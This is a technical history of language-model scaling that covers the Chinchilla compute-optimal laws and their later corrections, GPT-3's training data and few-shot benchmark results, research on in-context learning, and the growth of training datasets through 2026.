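The last model in the table comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and data.

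- Training curves. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. For 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss at that point. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
- Equal compute. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each, giving small models more text and large models less. For each budget the losses formed a valley. They fitted a parabola to it and took the lowest point as the best size, which grew as C^0.49.
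- A formula. They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs, and it gave C^0.46.

The equation has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

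To find the best division of a budget C, replace D with C/(6N). A larger N then shrinks the penalty for size and increases the penalty for data, and the loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so with ten times the compute, the best model has about 3.2 times the parameters and trains on about 3.2 times the text.

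Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. From their training curves, they calculated that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion needs 205 billion, and one with 67 billion needs 1.5 trillion. People shortened this to a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The rule shows how GPT-3's compute should have been divided:

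6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

N = √(3.15 × 10^23 ÷ 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, it would have done better to train a model 3.4 times smaller on 3.4 times as much text. Making the best use of 175 billion parameters would have taken 3.7 to 4.2 trillion tokens, and 12 to 14 times as much compute as OpenAI used.

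### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, so Hoffmann and colleagues could test the prediction directly. For Gopher's compute, the three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, a small difference next to the fourfold reduction in size.

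Chinchilla did better on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 academic subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also had a lower loss on every part of a large and varied text collection, but Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages.

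The comparison is imperfect because it rests on two large runs, and Chinchilla also used a slightly different tokenizer and an improved update rule, which lowered the loss in smaller tests. A smaller experiment at 10^21 FLOP was a fairer test. The best model size for that budget was 4.68 billion parameters according to OpenAI's law and 2.86 billion according to DeepMind's training curves. The researchers trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

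### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and much of the improvement comes near the end, when the corrections become small. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all their runs. The losses they measured partway through a run were therefore higher than those of runs planned to end at that point. This overestimate was largest at small compute budgets, where it favoured small models trained for longer, so the best model size would have seemed to rise too steeply with compute.

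Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the main cause was instead the omission of the embedding table from Kaplan's parameter counts. This omission makes almost no difference for large models. In DeepMind's designs, the table accounts for about half of all parameters in a model with 10 million other parameters, but about 0.2% in a model with 100 billion. As a small model grows, the count without the table rises proportionally faster than the full count, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute.

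To test this, they took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embedding parameters and simulated runs over the range of sizes that OpenAI had used. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five very small models. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters. Changing from OpenAI's type of schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas under Hoffmann's explanation it should have fallen. But their largest model had only 4.6 million parameters and read 16 tokens at a time, so this is weak evidence about schedules in larger models.

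*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's result by combining four of OpenAI's choices: the batch size, the long schedule, a warm-up in which the learning rate rises over the first 1.57 billion tokens, and a parameter count that excludes the network's last layer. The warm-up alone could distort results for small models. Many of OpenAI's models had fewer than about 80 million parameters, and at 20 tokens per parameter, a model that small would finish training before the warm-up ends.

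The parameter count therefore explains much of the gap, and the settings for small models probably contributed. In all these explanations, measurements on small models did not carry over to large ones, and none of the explanations supports OpenAI's exponent for models of GPT-3's size.

### An error in the Chinchilla formula

DeepMind's three estimates did not all agree either. Training curves and equal-compute runs both gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the published formula implied about 70 for a model of Chinchilla's size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

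DeepMind had not released its measurements, so the researchers at Epoch AI recovered them from a graph in the paper. Each dot stood for one model, and its position and colour showed the model's size, compute and loss. The digital file contained the exact position and colour of each dot, so the researchers could work out these values for 245 models. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula to the rest.

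They found two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data penalty about 13% too large for a typical dataset. More seriously, the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller number caused the program searching for the best values to stop too early. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the published range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. A range that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

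| | E | A | α | B | β | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fit | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Corrected fit | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The correction brought the formula into line with the other two methods, so it strengthened the advice Chinchilla is known for. But it affected anyone who had used the published constants for other calculations.

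With the corrected values, the formula gives an idea of what GPT-3's imbalance cost:

GPT-3 as trained: 1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132 ≈ 2.01

Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter: 1.817 + 0.091 + 0.084 ≈ 1.99

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses such small differences in loss more usefully, as the compute used divided by the compute needed to reach the same loss with the Chinchilla split between model size and data. For GPT-3 this ratio is about 1.6, so the Chinchilla split would have reached the same loss with about 60% of the compute. This is only a rough guide to an OpenAI model, because the constants come from DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

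The floor E also lowers the predicted gain from larger runs. Under OpenAI's law, which has no floor, ten times the compute always lowers the loss by 11%. In the corrected formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, which lowers a total loss of 1.99 by only 3%. The size of this drop does not show how much a model's abilities change, because the loss is an average over every token, easy and hard.

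### The laws in 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly supports the Chinchilla ratio but disputes the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests how much the results change when the original analysis is altered, and concludes that the guidance is robust. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula has no theoretical basis and fits measurements worse than standard machine-learning methods do. It recommends training a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D instead.

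*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the parabolas used in the equal-compute method. A parabola is symmetrical around its lowest point, but the valley described by the Chinchilla formula is symmetrical only if α and β are equal.

Both the support and the criticism can be right because, for a given amount of compute, loss changes little when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. An equation can therefore be somewhat wrong about the loss and still give a good model size. Extending it to runs a thousand times larger is riskier. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their line for the best model size bent slightly downwards at high compute, so the best models there may be even smaller than the equation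 predicts.

The ratio also depends on the quality of the text. A 2024 study by Bi and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats 20 as a value calibrated on real training runs rather than a constant derived from the equation. The equation also does not cover repeated text, because the Chinchilla experiments used less than one full pass through the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an equation that counts distinct tokens and total training tokens separately, and tests it on five published sets of results.

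### Why developers train beyond 20 tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It ignores the cost of using the model afterwards, which takes about two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes:

total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens in use

A smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it. It can match a larger one if it trains on enough extra text. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would reach Chinchilla's loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute:

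extra training: 7.7 × 10^23 − 5.9 × 10^23 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

saving in use: 2 × (70 − 35) billion = 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token

The savings from running the smaller model offset its extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each. A popular assistant can reach that total quickly. The smaller model also needs half as much memory, so it runs on cheaper hardware.

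Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) worked this out in general, for both compute and money, in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They found that developers who expect about a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla equation only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, it overestimated the benefit of additional tokens at extreme ratios. A developer planning a small, heavily trained model therefore needs test runs at similar ratios. The developer also needs much more text than the Chinchilla rule would require for a model of that size.

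## 2020: GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

People can usually do a new language task after reading an instruction and perhaps an example or two, but the best language systems of early 2020 still needed fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, could do tasks well from the prompt alone.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls learning from the prompt "in-context learning". The prompt contains an instruction, some solved examples or both, and the model continues the text. The examples influence the answer through attention, but they don't affect answers to other prompts. Unlike fine-tuning, which makes lasting changes to a model's parameters, in-context learning leaves the parameters fixed.

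Brown and colleagues thought in-context learning might improve as models grew, because loss had already fallen smoothly between 100 million and 17 billion parameters. Learning in context helps lower loss because ordinary text often repeats a small task several times in a row, as a vocabulary list does, and a model predicts the later items better if it picks up the pattern from the earlier ones.

### Eight models and their training text

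OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens and could take in up to 2,048 tokens at once, a limit called the context window. The models used GPT-2's design, except that every other layer used sparser attention, which skips many pairs of tokens.

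Following the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI put its compute into large models rather than more text. The version with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, a retrained BERT with 355 million parameters that had processed nearly seven times as many tokens. (By DeepMind's later formula, the largest model should have been less than a third of its size.)

The training text came from five sources:

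| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The discrepancy in the WebText2 row is larger. The row lists 2.9 passes through the data, but 22% of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which makes about 3.5 passes through 19 billion tokens.

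WebText2, one of the sources OpenAI preferred, supplied 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the tokens used in training. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting from repeating such sources in exchange for better text. About 93% of the words were English.

Common Crawl needed the most work. OpenAI downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly collections between 2016 and 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes. A simple classifier learned to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages, and gave every page a score between 0 and 1. The program then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. With the distribution OpenAI chose, this gives:

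probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for a score of 0.5, and 1 in 512 for a score of 0. Keeping a few low-scoring pages preserved some variety. "Quality" here means resemblance to the three sources the classifier used as examples. Another program shrank the data by about 10% on average by removing documents that largely repeated others.

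### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

Here is an invented prompt for translation:

> Translate English into French.
> cat = chat
> milk = lait
> bread =

The most probable continuation should be "pain". A prompt with several solved examples, like this one, is called few-shot. If the line about the cat were the only example, the prompt would be one-shot, and with just the instruction and the question it would be zero-shot. In their few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues usually gave between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the context window. They drew the examples at random from the task's training set and often left out the instruction.

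For a multiple-choice question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, averaged per token so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. Some answers are probable after almost any question because their words are common. On three datasets they corrected for this by dividing:

score = p(answer | the full question) ÷ p(answer | only the word "Answer:")

More examples in the prompt did not always help, so where separate validation data existed, OpenAI's researchers tried several numbers of examples on it and used the best number on the test. Few-shot prompting therefore still used some labelled data, though far less than fine-tuning.

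### Where GPT-3 did well and badly

The table compares GPT-3 with the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues found. Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the table gives another measure.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
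| Natural Questions, typed into Google | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 without searching documents |
| CoQA, questions in conversation (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE, high-school reading | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

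The LAMBADA result partly reflects the prompt's format. Each passage stops just before its last word, but nothing in the text indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. The few-shot prompt marked the gap with a blank and showed solved examples. This format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one solved example, accuracy was lower than with none.

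TriviaQA tests how many facts a model has stored in its parameters. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 outscored a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents for the answer. On Natural Questions, it scored below a fine-tuned T5 that also answered without searching documents, and a system that did search them reached 44.5%. Brown and colleagues suggested that these questions require finer details from Wikipedia than GPT-3 had retained.

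GPT-3 translated much better into English than out of it, probably because most of its training text was English and its tokenizer had been built for English. Its French-to-English score was higher than the best supervised result in the table, but Brown and colleagues doubted that the supervised result was the true state of the art.

GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two pieces of text. On ANLI, a natural language inference dataset designed to defeat existing models, it labelled 40.2% of the hardest set correctly. Guessing gives about 33%, and the best fine-tuned system reached 48.3%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and rewording the prompt did not help. One possible cause is that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right. BERT's advantage on SQuAD fits this explanation, but OpenAI did not train a model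 of GPT-3's size that used the text on both sides of each word, so the explanation remained untested.

Across the SuperGLUE tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT, a model from 2018, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 needed very few labeled examples to match BERT, but it had about 500 times as many parameters.

For some tasks, there was no fine-tuned model to compare with GPT-3. It correctly answered 65.2% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, while college applicants averaged 57%. Brown and colleagues also asked about 80 people to tell real news articles from ones GPT-3 had written for the same headlines. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, but they recognised 86% of the articles from a deliberately bad model.

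### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

As Kaplan and colleagues had predicted, the loss followed nearly the same power law over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight bend. Performance on individual tasks did not follow a single curve. The next table shows few-shot accuracy for all eight models. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, so guessing gives 50%. In the last column, the model has to recover a word with random symbols or spaces inserted between its letters.

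| Parameters | Winogrande | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication | Removing symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 51.3% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 350 million | 52.6% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 760 million | 57.5% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 59.1% | 4.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 62.6% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 67.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
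| 13 billion | 70.0% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 77.7% | 100% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 67.2% |

Accuracy on Winogrande improved steadily as the models grew. Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed near zero through a fiftyfold increase in size, then rose to 80% with the largest model. That model got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right.

Part of the jump comes from how the experiment was set up. The largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest, while every earlier step in size is less than threefold, so a steady climb between 13 and 175 billion parameters would also look abrupt. The scoring also contributes, because an answer counted only if every digit was right. If a model gets each of three digits right independently with probability p, its score is p³, so roughly doubling p from 0.44 to 0.93 raises the score from 8.5% to 80%.

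Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17 of them, so the model had not simply memorised the sums. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

Few-shot results generally improved faster with model size than zero-shot results. On Winogrande, the smallest model did slightly worse with examples than without (51.3% against 52.0%), while the largest did 7.5 points better with them. This supported OpenAI's hypothesis that larger models make better use of a prompt. But no one could have predicted from the loss alone that the ability to add would appear between 13 and 175 billion parameters, or that performance on WiC would stay at chance.

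### Test questions in the training data

Many benchmarks, or the web pages used to make them, are on the internet, so training text taken from the web may include the test questions. This is called test-set contamination. OpenAI tried to prevent it by removing from the training text any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test, along with some of the text around it. A bug made the filter miss overlaps in long documents such as books. OpenAI discovered the bug after training, when retraining the model would have cost too much.

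Brown and colleagues therefore estimated the effect afterwards. For each benchmark, they flagged every question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 words long, with the training text, and scored GPT-3 on the rest. If memorised answers had inflated the original score, this second score should be lower.

The search flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed when those questions were excluded. On LAMBADA, it flagged 43% of the passages, and accuracy was 86.0% on the rest, compared with 86.4% on the full set. It also flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading tests, including DROP. In every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the question and its answer.

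Two results looked more doubtful. GPT-3's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 82.3% to 79.3% on the clean questions. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it could memorise far less, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the result with an asterisk. They also marked the result on Winograd, an older test similar to Winogrande, because 132 of its 273 problems were in the training text in a different format. They dropped several language-modelling tests altogether because the training text contained almost all of them.

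The method has two weaknesses. The clean questions may be easier than the flagged ones, which could hide an effect of memorisation, though it would be surprising if the two effects cancelled out on so many benchmarks. The search also found only exact word sequences, so a paraphrased question would count as clean. The check still makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain GPT-3's results in general, but it is weaker evidence about any single test.

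### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had already seen in training. They described a range of possibilities, from recognising examples just like those in the training text to learning a completely new skill. Translation must be closer to recognition, because 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn French from.

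The paper's best evidence that GPT-3 could learn something new from examples in the prompt came from word-unscrambling puzzles, which are rare in ordinary text. When the puzzle was to remove symbols inserted into a word, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. But the instruction used without examples was only to unscramble the letters, and it was the same for all five kinds of scrambling, so the examples may have helped largely by showing GPT-3 which puzzle it had to solve. On reversed words, it scored below 1% however many examples it received.

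In 2022 researchers replaced the labels in the prompt's examples with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative", and accuracy barely fell. The examples still showed what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format the answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) concludes that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but that they did if learning also includes adapting to the format and the possible answers. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) takes the same finding as evidence that examples mainly identify a task. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, in-context learning must arise if the pre-training text is a mixture of many tasks.

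Other experiments showed that recognition is only part of the explanation. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured two abilities separately in GPT-3 and two other families of models. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples, even when their labels are wrong. Task learning means picking up a link between inputs and labels that pre-training did not supply, such as "blue" for good reviews and "green" for bad ones. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and improved with more examples. This could explain why random labels did little harm in some tests, and why GPT-3 gained more from examples than its smaller versions did.

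The two abilities can also compete with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed both through pre-training in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that the model was worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

More recently, researchers have looked for the two processes inside the network. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces recognition and learning to different heads. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), researchers take the internal representation of a task that a model formed from examples and restore it while the model processes a prompt with no examples or instructions. The model still performs the task, so the examples must have produced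 a reusable internal signal of which task to do.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines how such a signal forms in transformers trained on artificial sequences, each produced by one of a fixed number of random processes. One part of the network averages information across the whole sequence to produce a list of numbers that identifies the process. As training continues, the information in that list approaches its maximum, which is 6 bits for 64 processes (log₂ 64).

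Such a network recognises one of a known set of tasks, but in other controlled experiments transformers have inferred mathematical functions they had not met in training, according to the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026). The survey also reports that a greater variety of training tasks leads to more general learning. The evidence therefore suggests that models combine recognition with learning, in proportions that vary with the task and the model, so *Beyond Prediction* (2026) asks the narrower question of which parts of a task's definition a model recovers from the examples.

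### Why GPT-3 was not yet an assistant

GPT-3 had learned to continue text the way its training documents did, and it processed requests as text to continue too. For example, the sentence "Write a thank-you letter to my grandmother for the scarf" might appear on the web in a list of writing exercises. A probable continuation is therefore another exercise, such as "Write a letter to a neighbour about a lost cat", which is a reasonable prediction but useless as an answer.

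Brown and colleagues ran into this problem when they used GPT-3 to generate news articles. Given only the opening sentence of a story, the model often treated it as a tweet and produced replies. To get articles reliably, they had to put three complete ones in the prompt. Users could steer GPT-3 this way, but they had to find suitable examples for each kind of request, and the examples took up part of the context window every time.

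Even when GPT-3 identified the right kind of text, nothing in its training favored a true or considerate answer over a merely probable one. For example, OpenAI tested 388 occupations, and GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of them with a male word than a female one. The training loss also weighted every token equally, so an error in a crucial fact counted no more than an error in a minor word.

Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach its limits. They noted that a virtual assistant has to act towards a goal, and suggested learning that goal from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this approach for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and judgements.

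## 2012–2026: The growth of training data and the supply of text

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and AlexNet on 1.2 million images, a ratio of 250,000 to one. However, the closest equivalent to an image is a sequence of 2,048 tokens, because each is a single input to the network. By that count, the two networks had a similar number of training examples. GPT-3 processed about 146 million sequences, and AlexNet processed 108 million images over 90 passes through its dataset.

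### Counting images, tokens and sequences

| What counts as one example | AlexNet | GPT-3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct image or token | 1.2 million | about 238 billion | 200,000 times |
| An image or token, counting repeats | 108 million | 300 billion | 2,800 times |
| An image or sequence, counting repeats | 108 million | 146 million | 1.4 times |

The ratio of 250,000 matches none of these rows, because it compares distinct images with tokens that include repeats.

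The number of distinct examples matters for supply and human effort. Someone has to label each image or write each sentence once, however often the network then processes it. Compute depends on the count with repeats, since every pass costs the same. AlexNet used about 4.3 billion operations to learn from one image and GPT-3 about 1.05 trillion to learn from one token, so the growth in compute breaks down like this:

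2,800 (number of examples) × 240 (operations per example) ≈ 670,000

Most of the increase in the number of examples therefore came from a change of unit, but compute did increase. Dividing the number of sequences by the number per batch gives the number of updates.

A sequence of text can also give a model more information to learn from than a labelled image. AlexNet's target for each image was a single label, which carried at most 10 bits. GPT-3 had a target at every token. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 could carry up to 15.6 bits, but most text is fairly predictable. If GPT-3's final loss was about 2.0 nats per token, as the corrected Chinchilla formula suggests, the average token still carried 2.9 bits that the model could not predict. A sequence of 2,048 tokens would then carry about 5,900 bits, nearly 600 times as much as a label.

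The number of bits per parameter also indicates how hard the data would be to memorise. AlexNet's labels contained 0.2 bits per parameter, while GPT-3's distinct tokens contained about 690 billion bits, or 3.9 per parameter. Much of that information is unpredictable detail from which a model learns nothing general, so bits are a better guide to how hard the data is to memorise than to how much the model learns.

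### Why databases disagree about the same model

Brown and colleagues listed 499 billion tokens of text for GPT-3, but the model did not process all of them. It covered 44% of the filtered Common Crawl and 43% of one book collection, and went through the other sources more than once. Assuming that no source repeated before it ran out, the number of distinct tokens was:

180 (Common Crawl) + 19 (WebText2) + 12 (Books1) + 24 (Books2) + 3 (Wikipedia) = 238 billion

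GPT-3's dataset contained 499 billion tokens. During training, the model processed 300 billion tokens if repeats are counted, or 238 billion if each token is counted only once. Any of these three numbers can reasonably be given as the dataset's size. Epoch AI lists a fourth, 374 billion words, which is the 499 billion tokens converted at 0.75 words per token.

The same list gives 9 trillion for DBRX, a model from Databricks, and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Databricks reported 12 trillion tokens, so the DBRX figure is evidently in words, while Llama 3's is in tokens. The unit for language is also unclear in Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, which gives it as tokens in one place and words in another. The chart's definition counts each distinct example once and says images should not be compared with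 text.

The figures for GPT-2 are the most confusing, because OpenAI published only the size of its text, 40 gigabytes in about 8 million documents. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts this at 4 billion tokens, while Epoch AI lists 11 billion. *BLiMP* (2019), which introduced a test of English grammar, estimates 8 billion tokens, but it assumes five to six bytes per word, so its result is a number of words. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* also arrives at 8 billion words, and dividing by 0.75 words per token gives Epoch AI's 11 billion tokens.

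Two direct counts suggest a slightly lower number. Kaplan and colleagues found 22.9 billion tokens in the 96 gigabytes of WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. At that ratio, the original's 40 gigabytes would hold about 9.5 billion. The *openwebtext dataset* notes report 9.04 billion tokens across 8.01 million documents in an open copy of the collection. The true figure is therefore probably between 9 and 10 billion, so 4 billion is too low by more than half.

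Estimates differ more for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without stating its dataset size. Our World in Data gives almost 13 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives 4.9 trillion words. Both figures could describe the same training run, since 13 trillion tokens are 9.75 trillion words, or about two passes through 4.9 trillion words.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, gives each entry a 90% range. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction for values labelled confident, 10 for likely and 31 for speculative. Two databases can therefore differ by a factor of two or three and still be within the stated error, even for confident values.

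### How fast datasets grew

The published growth rates differ as much as the sizes do.

| Datasets and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, up to 2022 | 1.2 times | 40 months |
| Language, 1990 to 2022 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Large language models, 2010 to 2024 | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
| All kinds, 2010 to 2024 | about 2.4 times | 9 to 10 months |
| Language, 2010 to 2024 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
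| Language, 2010 to 2025 | 3.7 times | 6.4 months |

The first two rates correspond to 0.09 and 0.22 orders of magnitude a year. The third comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who fitted a line to about 80 models for a later revision. Our World in Data published the fourth and fifth rates, and Epoch AI published the last.

The starting year explains part of the difference. Datasets became much larger around 2014 and 2015, and a trend line that starts in 1990 averages this faster growth with two slower decades.

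The choice of models also affects the fitted line. Epoch AI's list includes many language models from 2015 to 2020 that researchers trained on small standard collections of about 930,000 or 2 million words, but very few such models from later years. The line therefore rises partly because the small datasets drop out, even if the largest ones grow more slowly. One of the largest, the dataset for Google's 2016 translation system, already had 390 billion words, slightly more than GPT-3's four years later.

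To see how fast the largest datasets grew after GPT-3, one can compare its 499 billion tokens with the 36 trillion listed for Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released 4.9 years later:

(36 trillion ÷ 499 billion)^(1 ÷ 4.9) ≈ 2.4 times a year

Growth of 3.7 times a year would have required about 310 trillion tokens by then. The largest labelled image collections grew at nearly the same rate as the largest text datasets, from 1.28 million images in ImageNet in 2012 to nearly 3 billion in JFT-3B in 2021. The rate for vision in the table is much lower because many researchers kept using ImageNet or MNIST, an older set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

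Growth in training data of about 2.4 times a year also fits the scaling laws. Under the Chinchilla rule, training data should grow with the square root of compute. Epoch AI measured fivefold yearly growth in compute, which implies that data should grow about 2.2 times a year.

### Dataset sizes up to 2026

| Model | Developer | Released | Text in the dataset, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
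| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |

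Apart from GPT-3's, these sizes come from Epoch AI. Its list also includes 150 trillion for the larger version of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, and 23 trillion for the smaller version. Since the two versions were released together, the sixfold difference looks more like the result of a rough estimate than a real difference in their training text.

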